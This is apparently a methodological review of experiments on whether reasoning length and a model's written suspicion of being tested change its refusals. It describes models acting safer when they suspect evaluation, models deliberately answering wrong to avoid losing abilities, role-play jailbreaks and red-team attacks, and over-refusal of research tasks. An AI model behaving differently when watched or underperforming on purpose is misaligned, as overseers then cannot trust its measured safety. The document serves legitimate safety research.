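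Using several graders has limited benefit. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that graders often disagreed about the same output, so disagreements can show people which outputs to label first. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, since the classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong on some kinds of request. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the best single grader scored 0.81 at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, and combining six graders raised the score only to about 0.85.

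Grading only the answer prevents the trace's length from directly affecting the grader and takes less work than grading both, but it ignores harmful detail in the trace. The experimenter can instead grade the trace and the answer separately, but this requires human labels for each, and the trace grades are still prone to errors that grow with length.

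## One causal question, several interventions: does saying "this is a test" change behaviour?

Reasoning models sometimes write in their traces that the user may be testing them. If that thought makes a model refuse more often, safety tests overstate how often it would refuse ordinary users. Several groups have edited traces to test whether it does. Their results range from almost no effect to a large one, in which a model's share of safe answers rose from 9 to 96 percent. The groups made different edits at different positions in the trace, and they used different comparisons and prompts. Each of these choices affected what they could find.

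### A sentence at the start of the trace

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, report the largest effect. They gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests, each with role-play instructions to answer as an amoral character who never refuses. They then began the model's trace by saying that the user "seems to be evaluating my safety and testing my boundaries", followed by the unfinished sentence "So I should". The share of safe answers rose by 33 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models.

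| Model | Safe answers, untouched trace | Safe answers, sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98 percent for QwQ-32B.)

A rise of 87 points over 313 prompts is too large to be chance, but the idea of a test may not explain all of it, because the edited traces were compared with untouched traces rather than with traces that began with a neutral sentence. The added text also names safety as the thing at stake, prompts an immediate decision with "So I should", and opens the trace with a comment about the user, which may pull the model out of the role-play. A sham edit such as "The user seems to be writing a story and developing a character here. So I should" would show how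 much of the rise comes from these other features.

Other results in the same paper suggest that recognising a test isn't enough by itself to make a model's answers safe. In one condition, Fan and colleagues left the trace unedited and put recent test questions into the system prompt, along with an instruction to consider whether the model was being evaluated. DeepSeek-R1 recognised a test in 92 percent of its traces, yet only 7 percent of its answers were safe.

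### Before and after the model's own sentence

Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom used the model's own words instead in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which Goodfire published in May 2026. They took traces in which a model had mentioned a test, then sampled continuations from just before and just after the sentence containing the mention. According to Aranguri, the mention caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on FORTRESS, a set of jailbreak-style harmful requests.

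The sentence in this design is on-policy and stands where the model put it. The weakness is on the other side of the comparison, because a model that continues from just before the sentence may mention the test anyway. If this happens in a share g of continuations, and the later mention has the same effect as the original one, then:

Measured difference = (1 − g) × effect of the mention

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) tried the same design on Qwen3-32B and found that the same kind of mention reappeared in 66 percent of the continuations, often in the very next sentence. A true effect of 30 points would then have appeared as about 10. They treated the experiment as uninterpretable for that model.

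A likely reason for the return is that the suspicion comes mostly from the prompt. Aranguri measured the probability of a test mention throughout Kimi K2.5's traces. Whether a given rollout contained a mention explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in this probability, while whether its prompt ever produced one explained 24.9 percent. Sampling from before the sentence therefore removes the written statement but leaves most of the suspicion in place, so the design measures the added effect of writing the suspicion down.

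### Three experiments with controls

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found much smaller effects in eight open-weight models. They ran three experiments using four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering harmful requests, scenarios that make misbehaviour attractive, moral dilemmas and political statements.

- For insertion, they added a sentence about being evaluated to traces that had none, either at the very start or about a third of the way through. Their sham edit was a sentence about the model's own thinking, at the same position, that had nothing to do with evaluation.
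- For removal, they cut traces just before the first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished its reasoning without one, up to a limit of 20 attempts. The control resampled from just after the mention and so kept it.
- For the natural comparison, they ran each prompt ten times without editing anything. They compared the majority answer among traces that mentioned a test with the majority answer among those that didn't.

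They measured the shifts with an effect size usually called Cohen's w:

w = √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i when the trace mentions a test, and qᵢ is the share when it doesn't. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting a mention a third of the way through the trace never gave an effect above 0.06 on any benchmark, and removing mentions never gave one above 0.12. In the natural comparison, no answer category shifted by more than 3.7 percentage points.

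On the political statements, the effect depended heavily on where the test was mentioned. A mention at the start moved answers toward noncommittal ones by 11.3 points relative to the sham edit (w = 0.27), whereas the same kind of mention a third of the way through had almost no effect (w = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so the mention reflects the answer rather than causing it.

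An early decision is plausible, and the result at the start shows that the words can change an answer when they come first. But a weak edit would produce the same null result in the middle. The inserted sentences were generic and off-policy, and a third of the way through, everything the model had already written could outweigh them. The sham edit controls for the disruption of inserting any sentence, but it doesn't rule out a weak edit, because a model that ignores foreign text may ignore both the sham and the real sentence. Inserting an explicit decision, such as "I will refuse this", at the same point would have shown whether any sentence there could still change the answer.

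The removal experiment often reached its limit of 20 attempts. If a continuation mentions a test again with probability g, all 20 attempts fail with probability g²⁰, which is about 0.02 percent when g is 66 percent but 36 percent when g is 95 percent. Frequent failures therefore suggest that, on some prompts, the model almost always mentions a test again. If those prompts drop out, the ones left are those on which the model's suspicion was weakest. Even a successful removal may leave the suspicion intact, as Knecht and colleagues acknowledge.

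The natural comparison avoids edits, but majority votes can bias it when the groups differ in size. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 80 percent of the time whether or not its reasoning mentions a test, and one of its ten traces contains a mention. That trace ends in refusal 80 percent of the time, while most of the other nine do so 98 percent of the time, so the mention appears to lower refusals by 18 percentage points. Such splits are common when mentions are rare. If each trace has a 5 percent chance of containing one, about four fifths of the prompts with any mention have exactly one. On prompts that a model usually refuses, this bias could hide a real increase in refusals. Comparing the two groups' refusal rates instead of their majority votes would avoid it.

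### Pooling opposite effects

The averages also hide differences between models. On the political statements, mentions moved gpt-oss-120b's answers to the left by 26.1 points, while other models that changed became more noncommittal, and these movements partly cancelled out. On harmful requests, most of the effect came from Qwen3-32B, and every other model had a w below 0.08. A pooled effect of 2 points could come from one model in eight shifting by 16 points while the rest don't move.

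Opposite effects can also occur within one model, because "a test" can mean different things. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests* gives an example in which a single piece of reasoning contains two readings: the user may be checking whether the model will refuse, or may want to see how well it can produce a realistic fake document.

Zhuang and Aranguri measured this difference in Qwen3-32B, using 500 rollouts for each of 55 FORTRESS prompts chosen because they produced many test mentions. The model refused in 34.7 percent of rollouts that didn't mention a test, 42.6 percent of those that described a test of its capabilities, such as following instructions, and 79.8 percent of those that described a test of its safety. Part of the gap between safety mentions and no mention comes from the mix of prompts, since it falls from 45 to 35 points when each prompt counts equally.

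They then replaced one sentence in a trace that did not mention testing, and sampled 50 continuations for each of 52 prompts. Compared with the generic sentence "The user is testing me," all six sentences about testing safety raised refusals, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of five about testing capability lowered them, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. (A sentence in the paper's results and a figure caption reverse these directions, but its discussion and its comparisons of refusal rates support this reading.) A sentence about testing "my ability to refuse" led to 21.9 points more refusals than one about following complex instructions.

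The reference sentence also mentions a test, so the experiment shows that the kind of test matters, but it doesn't show the effect of mentioning a test at all. The word "refuse" may also encourage refusal even without the idea of a test. Fan and colleagues' sentence raises a similar problem because it brings up safety. A sham edit could keep "refuse" but leave out the test, for example "The user knows about my ability to refuse."

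### Behaviour that outlasts the words

If mentioning a test causes the behaviour, removing every mention should remove the behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested this on models that had learned in training to add type hints (optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a function expects) more often in tests than in deployment. Resampling eliminated every detected mention of a test, but the gap in type hints between tests and deployment was still 7.0 percent in the main model and 65.3 percent in a smaller one.

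A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a similar experiment on a model with 49 billion parameters. The model used type hints in about 70 percent of its answers when told it was in a test and 12 percent when told it was in deployment, and nearly all the excess came with an explicit mention of the test. After up to 20 rounds of resampling to remove these mentions, about half the affected answers still had type hints. This implies an overall rate of roughly 40 percent, rather than the 10 percent or so that the original pattern would suggest.

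When the researcher told the model to answer without reasoning, the rate was only about 25 percent. The reasoning therefore seems to have passed on the test's influence without mentioning the test, perhaps through remarks about professional coding standards. In both experiments, training had linked a simple habit to tests, and the UK AISI prompts explicitly told the model it was being tested. The results show that the behaviour can persist even when the reasoning does not mention a test, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

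Evidence from QwQ-32B, whose safe answers rose the most in Fan and colleagues' experiment, supports the same conclusion. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the trace. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values for ordinary sentences almost eliminated the mentions. Refusals also fell, even in rollouts that had no mentions to begin with. The text of the mentions accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the fall, while about half came from a component of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal.

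These figures are consistent with the jump from 9 to 96 percent, because an inserted sentence can be enough to make a model refuse even if the model's own mentions explain few of its refusals. Feng and colleagues also measured a share of the effect of changing neurons, and changing those neurons altered more than the wording. Internal signals and written mentions are only loosely related. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the correlation between an internal measure of test awareness and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19 across six open-weight models.

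### Swapping the whole trace

*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) replaced entire traces instead of single sentences, and studied deliberate failure instead of refusal. Chaudhary gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B a document stating that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. The models often worked out the right answer and then chose a wrong one. For 2,419 questions that a model got wrong under the threat and right under a harmless document, Chaudhary left the threat in place but replaced the model's trace with the one from the harmless condition. In 2,402 of these cases, the original trace contained reasoning about the threat and the swap restored the correct answer.

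Chaudhary concludes that the reasoning about the test caused the failures, but the model could have copied the answer from the clean replacement trace. The clean trace printed as an example works out that 385 + 898 = 1283 and then names D as the correct option. Replacing the trace removed the reasoning about the threat and supplied the solution at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning about the test. It does show that the threat in the prompt seldom overrode an answer already stated in the trace.

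The choice of cases also favours a high success rate. On a set of science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini's traces showed an intention to fail in 382 cases where it gave the correct answer. In one, it announced that it would select B and submitted A. The swap experiment excluded these cases and included the 107 in which the model answered wrongly, so it concentrated on cases where the answer had followed the plan in the trace.

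A better test would cut the clean trace before it states or implies the answer and let the model finish. Another would supply a clean trace with an accidental arithmetic mistake. If the model repeats the wrong result, copying is enough to explain it. As a control, a sham swap would replace the original trace with a second one sampled under the same threat, to show how many answers recover by chance. This control matters most on the science and mathematics questions, where GPT-4o-mini still scored 68 percent under the threat.

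### Which differences matter

Aranguri and Bloom's result is the strongest evidence that mentioning a test changes behaviour, because the model wrote the sentence itself and the measured effect would be too small if the idea returned. The large differences between kinds of test also support this conclusion, since an edit that worked only by disrupting the trace would not be expected to raise or lower refusals depending on its content.

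The evidence for a small effect is broader and better controlled. Knecht and colleagues tested eight models on several kinds of behaviour, with sham edits as controls, and three methods with different weaknesses all gave small average effects. These results are a better guide than one striking model to whether a typical test mention signals a distorted result.

Differences between models explain only some of the disagreement. Kimi K2.5 was in both studies, and Knecht and colleagues found almost no shift in its answers to harmful requests. The prompts are a more likely explanation in that case. FORTRESS uses adversarial wording, while Knecht and colleagues used no jailbreaks and their models rarely gave unsafe answers. If only 2 percent of answers are harmful, a mention of testing that eliminated all harmful answers would lower the rate by 2 points and give a w of 0.14, still a small effect.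 In Fan and colleagues' experiment, QwQ-32B could have improved by 91 points. The position and origin of the sentence also differed, so the prompts may not be the whole explanation.

The two sides also measure different quantities. Aranguri and Bloom found mentions in about 3 to 6 percent of rollouts, and the model refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those rollouts. Even if the mention caused the whole difference, it would raise a benchmark's refusal rate by at most about one point (6 percent of 18). But UK AISI notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated more than 80 percent of the time in some alignment tests, where an 18-point effect would add about 14 points.

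On this evidence, a mention of testing probably makes some models refuse adversarial prompts more often, especially when it comes early and concerns safety, but has little effect on most benchmark averages. Running both designs on Kimi K2.5 with the same FORTRESS prompts, and reporting results by prompt, would test this directly.

### Null results in experiments on length

An experiment on reasoning length can produce a null result for the same reasons. If cutting traces short doesn't change the refusal rate, the model may have decided before the cut. Cutting earlier would reveal this, just as inserting a mention at the start revealed an effect that didn't appear when the mention was inserted a third of the way through.

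A consideration removed from the reasoning may also reappear in the visible answer. Counting how often this happens shows whether the experiment actually compared reasoning with and without that consideration.

The third possibility is that the edit is too weak. Adding "Wait" may produce 500 more tokens that only restate the request, or so few tokens that the two conditions hardly differ. Experimenters can detect the first problem by reading a sample of the added text, and the second by comparing the actual lengths of the reasoning. They can also insert an explicit decision to refuse or comply at the same point. If that also leaves the outcome unchanged, either the decision is already fixed or the model rejects inserted text, and the null result provides little evidence about what extra reasoning would do earlier in the trace.

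Finally, the average effect can be zero because refusals rise on some prompts and fall by the same amount on others, so experimenters also need to report results for each type of prompt.

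## What the threats imply for published findings on length and safety

Several of these errors can occur in one experiment, and together they can erase a large effect or create one. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of dangerous requests after short reasoning and 80 percent after long reasoning. Every short run finishes, but 10 percent of the long runs reach the output limit first, and the software counts them as non-refusals. The grader recognises 98 percent of refusals after short reasoning and 95 percent after long reasoning. Assume that it never labels any other answer as a refusal, and that the errors are independent, so that runs heading for a refusal fail to finish as often as the rest. Then:

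Observed rate = true rate × share of runs that finish × share of cases the grader catches

The upper half of the table shows this example. The lower half shows another, in which the outcome is harmful compliance and the software counts unfinished runs as safe.

| | True rate | Runs that finish | Cases the grader catches | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, short reasoning | 70% | 100% | 98% | 68.6% |
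| Refusals, long reasoning | 80% | 90% | 95% | 68.4% |
| Harmful compliance, short reasoning | 30% | 100% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Harmful compliance, long reasoning | 30% | 85% | 80% | 20.4% |

In the upper half, a real ten-point gain disappears. With 1,000 independent rollouts per condition, the margin of error would be about four points, so the experimenter would confidently rule out the true effect. In the lower half, length has no effect, but long reasoning seems to reduce harm by eight points, which is more than four standard errors with the same number of rollouts.

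The independence assumption is convenient but probably false. The observed rate for long reasoning would be 12 percent if all the unfinished runs in the lower half would have been harmful, and 24 percent if none would have been. False alarms on long outputs would then raise the observed rate.

### Asking for more reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues varied length by requesting different amounts of reasoning from OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The model writes the whole trace and ends it itself, so there is no outside text for it to react to. On arithmetic tasks in which an attacker tried to get a particular wrong answer, the attack success rate generally fell as reasoning grew, often to near zero.

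The results on dangerous requests depended on the test. One test combined 60 questions that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks, and the models' safety score rose almost steadily with more reasoning. The score averages only the worst tenth of the graded answers to each question, which is three or four answers out of 35. It would therefore rise if the answers became more uniform, even if their average safety stayed the same. Choosing the worst answers by the grader's scores also picks out answers the grader wrongly scored low. Either effect could explain part of the gain, but the paper doesn't show that either did.

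In another test, an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts per topic, and more reasoning brought little benefit. The grading in this test was flawed because the grader compared each answer with the original dangerous question, while the model had received a reworded request that OpenAI's policies might allow it to answer. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers show an answer about plagiarism that the grader marked as a failure although it contained nothing illegal. If such false alarms were equally common at every level of reasoning, they would make a real benefit look smaller. Without human labels at each level, readers can't distinguish a hidden benefit from no benefit. The researchers report perfect agreement between people and an automated grader only for a much simpler task, in which the attacker wanted the model to output one fixed word.

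The measure of reasoning used in the tests with this attacker could bias the result in the other direction. The plots show the total compute used over a series of attempts, which ends at the first success. A series that succeeds immediately contains one answer, while a series that always fails contains 25. If the researchers grouped the series by compute actually used, low compute would be associated with successful attacks even if the length of each trace had no effect. Grouping by the requested level would largely avoid this. The main text doesn't specify which grouping they used, the number of samples per prompt, or a rule for unfinished runs.

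The same researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, in random order and without knowing the level, and expert human judges assessed the results. This removes the automated grader and the attackers' expectations as sources of bias. The attackers averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest and around 16 at the three levels between. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be just over two standard errors.

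Each successful attack was then tried at the other four reasoning levels. These attacks worked 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest. But the attacks tried at the lowest level had all succeeded at higher levels, while those tried at the highest had succeeded at lower ones. If more reasoning makes a model harder to attack, the attacks found at high levels are stronger, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of more reasoning. It wouldn't create an apparent benefit if the reasoning level made no difference.

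Whether longer reasoning appears safer can depend on how length is measured. In one study, attacks succeeded less often when more reasoning was requested. But at every requested level except the lowest, they succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount.

Reasoning effort may help most when a model has to work out that a request is dangerous. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the rate at which the model failed to identify the harmful objective fell from 72.7 percent at the lowest effort setting to 13.0 percent at the highest. The model's training also matters. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

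### Emptying and extending the trace

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) edited the reasoning traces of six models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Two of the edits replaced the trace, one with an empty trace and the other with a single short sentence. A third edit extended the trace by blocking the closing marker and adding "Wait", until the marker had been blocked ten times or the trace reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses to 310 requests from StrongREJECT, with one rollout per request at temperature zero.

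| Model | Empty trace | One sentence | Usual reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| 70 billion | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

Responses became safer both when the researchers shortened the reasoning and when they extended it. Safety could in principle be lowest at a middle length. But the usual reasoning was the only condition without an intervention, so some of the improvement may come from the intervention itself rather than the change in length.

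Part of the safety gain from an empty trace comes from the grading. Jiang and colleagues graded the whole response, so removing the trace also removed any harmful text in it. They found that, across the DeepSeek models, 22.4 percent of responses to these requests combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. The average gain was 57 points, so the grading rule could account for about two fifths of it. Most of the gain would have remained if they had graded only the answers.

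For the extended traces, the same rule tends to understate the reported gain, because a longer trace has more room for harmful text. The gain could instead be overstated if the grader, LLaMA Guard, misses more harm in long outputs. It agreed with human labels on 88.2 percent of 272 outputs, the best of four graders, but the researchers had first discarded 88 outputs that the labellers were unsure about. All the labelled outputs also came from ordinary reasoning, so the check didn't measure the grader's accuracy on extended traces. Adding text to outputs barely affected LLaMA Guard in the tests by Eiras and colleagues, which makes a very large error less likely.

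The inserted words are a smaller concern in the one-sentence condition. The sentence had the model think it could answer "without thinking much", which favours compliance, yet responses became safer. In the extended condition, "Wait" might have made the models reverse their decisions. If reversals were equally likely in both directions, a 55 percent rate of safe responses would stay close to 50 percent. Such reversals can't explain a rise to 87 percent, but reversals mainly toward refusal could.

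Extending the trace helped much less on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, another collection. Four of the six models gained between 1.6 and 3.2 points, but with one rollout per prompt, the standard error of such a difference could be as high as 4.5 points. All six models improved, but they answered the same prompts, so the results are not six independent confirmations.

Removing a trace may also affect safety differently from shortening it. On WildJailbreak prompts, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* found little change in attack success as the reasoning limit fell from 1,024 tokens to 32, and a sharp drop only when almost no reasoning was left. Interpolating between the results for no reasoning and full reasoning would suggest a steady effect of length that the intermediate results don't support.

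### Forcing an answer at a budget

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave twelve open-weight models reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They used budget forcing, adding "Wait" to extend a trace and "Final Answer:" to start the answer. On 450 harmful requests, longer reasoning hardly changed the refusal rate, which stayed around 70 percent for one Qwen3 model. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the paper does not report checking those labels against human ones.

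Forcing an answer largely prevents runs from ending inside the trace, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the flat result. But the words "Final Answer:" could make the model refuse less often, mainly at small budgets, where the software cuts nearly every trace. Short reasoning would then look less safe than it is, which could hide a real harmful effect of long reasoning.

The repetition penalty that Wu and colleagues used might also interact with length. It makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. A long trace contains more different tokens, perhaps including those in the model's usual refusal, so the penalty could make refusals less likely after long reasoning than after short reasoning. Chance could also account for small differences. If each request ran once per budget, the difference between two budgets for one model would have a standard error of about three points.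 Nothing shows that the answer opening or the penalty distorted the results, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

When Wu and colleagues graded the traces instead of the answers, robustness fell by 20 to 40 percent as the budget grew. They explain that some decline is almost inevitable because every extra token is another chance for harmful content to appear. A constant risk of 0.2 percent per 100 tokens would produce harmful content in 0.2 percent of 100-token traces and 27 percent of 16,000-token ones. The decline therefore doesn't show that the model becomes more willing to help as it reasons. The decline matters mainly where users can read the trace.

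### Comparing different sets of traces

Jiang and colleagues also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This relationship can appear even if no trace becomes less safe as it grows, because the traces still running at 4,000 tokens are a different group from those running at 1,000.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two influences. They stop copies of each trace at regular intervals to get an answer, while the original continues. For any two lengths:

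Change in the curve = change within the traces that remain + change in which traces remain

Suppose that 70 of 100 traces would lead to a refusal if stopped at 500 tokens. Half the traces end before 1,000 tokens, and 45 of those 50 are refusals. Of the 50 that continue, 25 would have led to a refusal if stopped at 500 tokens, and 28 would if stopped at 1,000. The refusal rate among running traces falls from 70 to 56 percent, even though the traces that continued became safer. Losing the early refusals lowered the rate by 20 points, and the change in the remaining traces raised it by six.

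Zhou, Rong and Lin found this pattern in mathematics. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy among the traces still running fell by 4.4 points. The traces that remained had improved by 20.0 points, but the removal of finished traces from the average had lowered it by 24.4 points. The remaining traces improved on average in all eleven configurations they tested.

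Unfinished runs made the decline look steeper still. When the researchers sorted a smaller model's traces by total length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended on their own. These figures show that selection can produce nearly all of an apparent length effect. Finding out how much of the relationship in SafeChain comes from selection would require the same calculation on refusals.

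### Testing whether the outcome is already settled

Ri and colleagues sampled far more than the other studies, running 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts on four open-weight models, with 32 rollouts per prompt with thinking and 32 without. They closed any trace that reached 16,384 tokens. Most prompts kept the same majority label. Where labels changed, thinking tended to make the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models comply more and gpt-oss-20b refuse more, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. If the study had used only harmful prompts, the results would have looked like a loss of safety in three models and would not have shown the fall in needless refusals.

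Even with 32 rollouts, chance can change many majority labels. If a model refuses a prompt 55 percent of the time both with and without thinking, its two majority labels will differ in about 45 percent of comparisons. Comparing two sets of 32 rollouts from the same condition would show how many labels change by chance alone. Majority labels can also hide real changes, so Ri and colleagues examined the refusal rate too and reached the same conclusion.

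Four classifiers voted on each answer, so a flaw in one had limited influence. An answer counted as a refusal only if at least three classifiers labeled it one, so a tie counted as compliance. If thinking led a model to give more cautious, partial answers, this rule could make thinking look less safe even if the answers contained no additional harmful detail.

In a separate test, the researchers sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each at several points and drew eight responses after each cut. With q for the share of refusals after a given cut, they measured disagreement as:

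Disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

The measure is zero when all the responses have the same outcome and one when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, which Ri and colleagues take as evidence that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. That conclusion follows if the model resumed reasoning after the cut. If it had to answer immediately, the measure shows only that the eight answers agreed. It would be zero both times even if the model refused all eight times after a fifth of the trace and complied all eight times after the full trace.

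A model's immediate and final answers can differ greatly. In another experiment, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction into correct mathematical reasoning, and only 32.2 percent of the model's immediate answers were correct. When the model continued reasoning, 93.6 percent of its final answers were correct, nearly the same as without the insertion. An experimenter who measured only one of these would misjudge the other.

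Ri and colleagues also have evidence that avoids this difficulty. They sampled 100 answers before and 100 after each point where the trace switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of the switches had no statistically significant effect. Samples of this size would miss many real changes of ten percentage points. But about three quarters of the switches came when at least 95 percent of answers already had the same outcome, and low power can't explain that agreement.

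Text added at the start of a trace can still change the outcome. A short safety reminder there lowered an Olmo model's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6 to 30.7 percent and raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 percent. The evidence for early decisions is therefore about the model's own later reasoning, and doesn't show that the trace has no influence.

### Switching reasoning on and training shorter traces

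Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, turned reasoning on and off in simulated jobs at an AI laboratory. Reasoning had minimal effect on how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with research, and slightly lowered refusals by a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In some traces, Opus considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the implications. Many of the refused tasks were safety research, so the drop in refusals doesn't mean that reasoning made Opus less safe.

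This design adds no text to the trace, but it doesn't keep the conversation fixed. Another model played the user and could go back to an earlier point after a refusal and try a different approach, so the count depends on which branches the researchers include. Suppose a model refuses on 30 percent of branches without reasoning and 20 percent with it, and the simulated user goes back once after each refusal.

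| Counting rule | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on any branch | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Average over branches | 19.5% | 12% | −7.5 points |
| Refusal on the last branch | 9% | 4% | −5 points |

Souly and colleagues report the three measures separately, which lets readers see whether a result depends on the rule. They also found that an automated grader had flagged some conversations as sabotage, but every flagged sample that people reviewed was a false alarm. With a true sabotage rate close to zero, grader errors alone could explain a difference in flags between reasoning on and off.

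Researchers can also change length through training. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) trained guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, on traces of different lengths. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, which averaged about 300 tokens, and then shortened each to a single sentence of about 15 tokens. Models trained on either version had an average F1 score of 0.841 on standard safety tests, over four generations per example. On tests with unfamiliar safety policies, models trained on the full traces scored 0.878 and those trained on the one-sentence versions scored 0.854.

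The trained models write their own traces, so these contain no foreign text, and the researchers compare the verdicts with existing labels, so there is no long answer to grade. But each short trace summarises a longer one, and DeepSeek-R1 had the correct label when it wrote the original. The summary can keep the decisive reason and leave out the search for it, which favours short reasoning. The result supports brief explanations for a guard model with familiar rules, but it gives little evidence on whether a chat model would refuse as reliably with shorter reasoning.

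### The smallest adequate experiment

For a single model, the main comparison should be between low and high reasoning effort, since the model then writes all the text. Two further conditions can test whether length alone is enough by extending the low-effort traces to the typical length of high-effort traces on the same prompt, one using "Wait" and the other a neutral "Next". The experiment requires a model with an effort setting and editable traces, such as gpt-oss-120b.

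| Condition | Rollouts on 200 harmful prompts | Rollouts on 100 harmless prompts | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| High effort | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Low effort, extended with "Wait" | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Low effort, extended with "Next" (sham edit) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Total | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

Each prompt gets ten rollouts per condition. Half the harmful prompts should be openly malicious and half ambiguous, with separate results for each group. The harmless prompts should resemble dangerous ones closely enough that the model sometimes refuses them.

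If refusals vary as much as in the earlier example with 2,000 rollouts per condition, the sampling error on the harmful prompts would be about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose people also label 500 random answers to harmful prompts in each condition and agree with the grader on 95 percent of them. Correcting each condition separately for grading errors would raise the standard error of the difference to about 2.1 points, which is still small enough to detect a six-point change with 80 percent power. Detecting only changes of 12 points or more would take a quarter as many prompts and labels.

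The labellers should record refusal and harmful help separately, without knowing the condition or the grader's verdict. The grader should see only the answer. If users can read the trace, it should be graded as a separate outcome. Experimenters can use a small pilot to find an output limit that lets at least 99 percent of runs finish in every condition. The unfinished runs could then change each rate by no more than one percentage point, however the experimenters count them.

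Suppose high effort raises refusals of harmful prompts by ten points. If extending the reasoning with "Wait" or with "Next" raises them by a similar amount, the extra length is probably enough to explain the gain. If only "Wait" does, the cause is more likely the doubt that word expresses. If neither does, and the extensions added as many tokens as high effort did, the benefit probably comes from what the model chooses to think about at high effort. The experimenter should also take 100 rollouts from each condition and, in separate copies, ask the model whether it wrote the reasoning.

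Most of the cost would be human time. At two minutes per answer, the 2,400 labels would take 80 hours.
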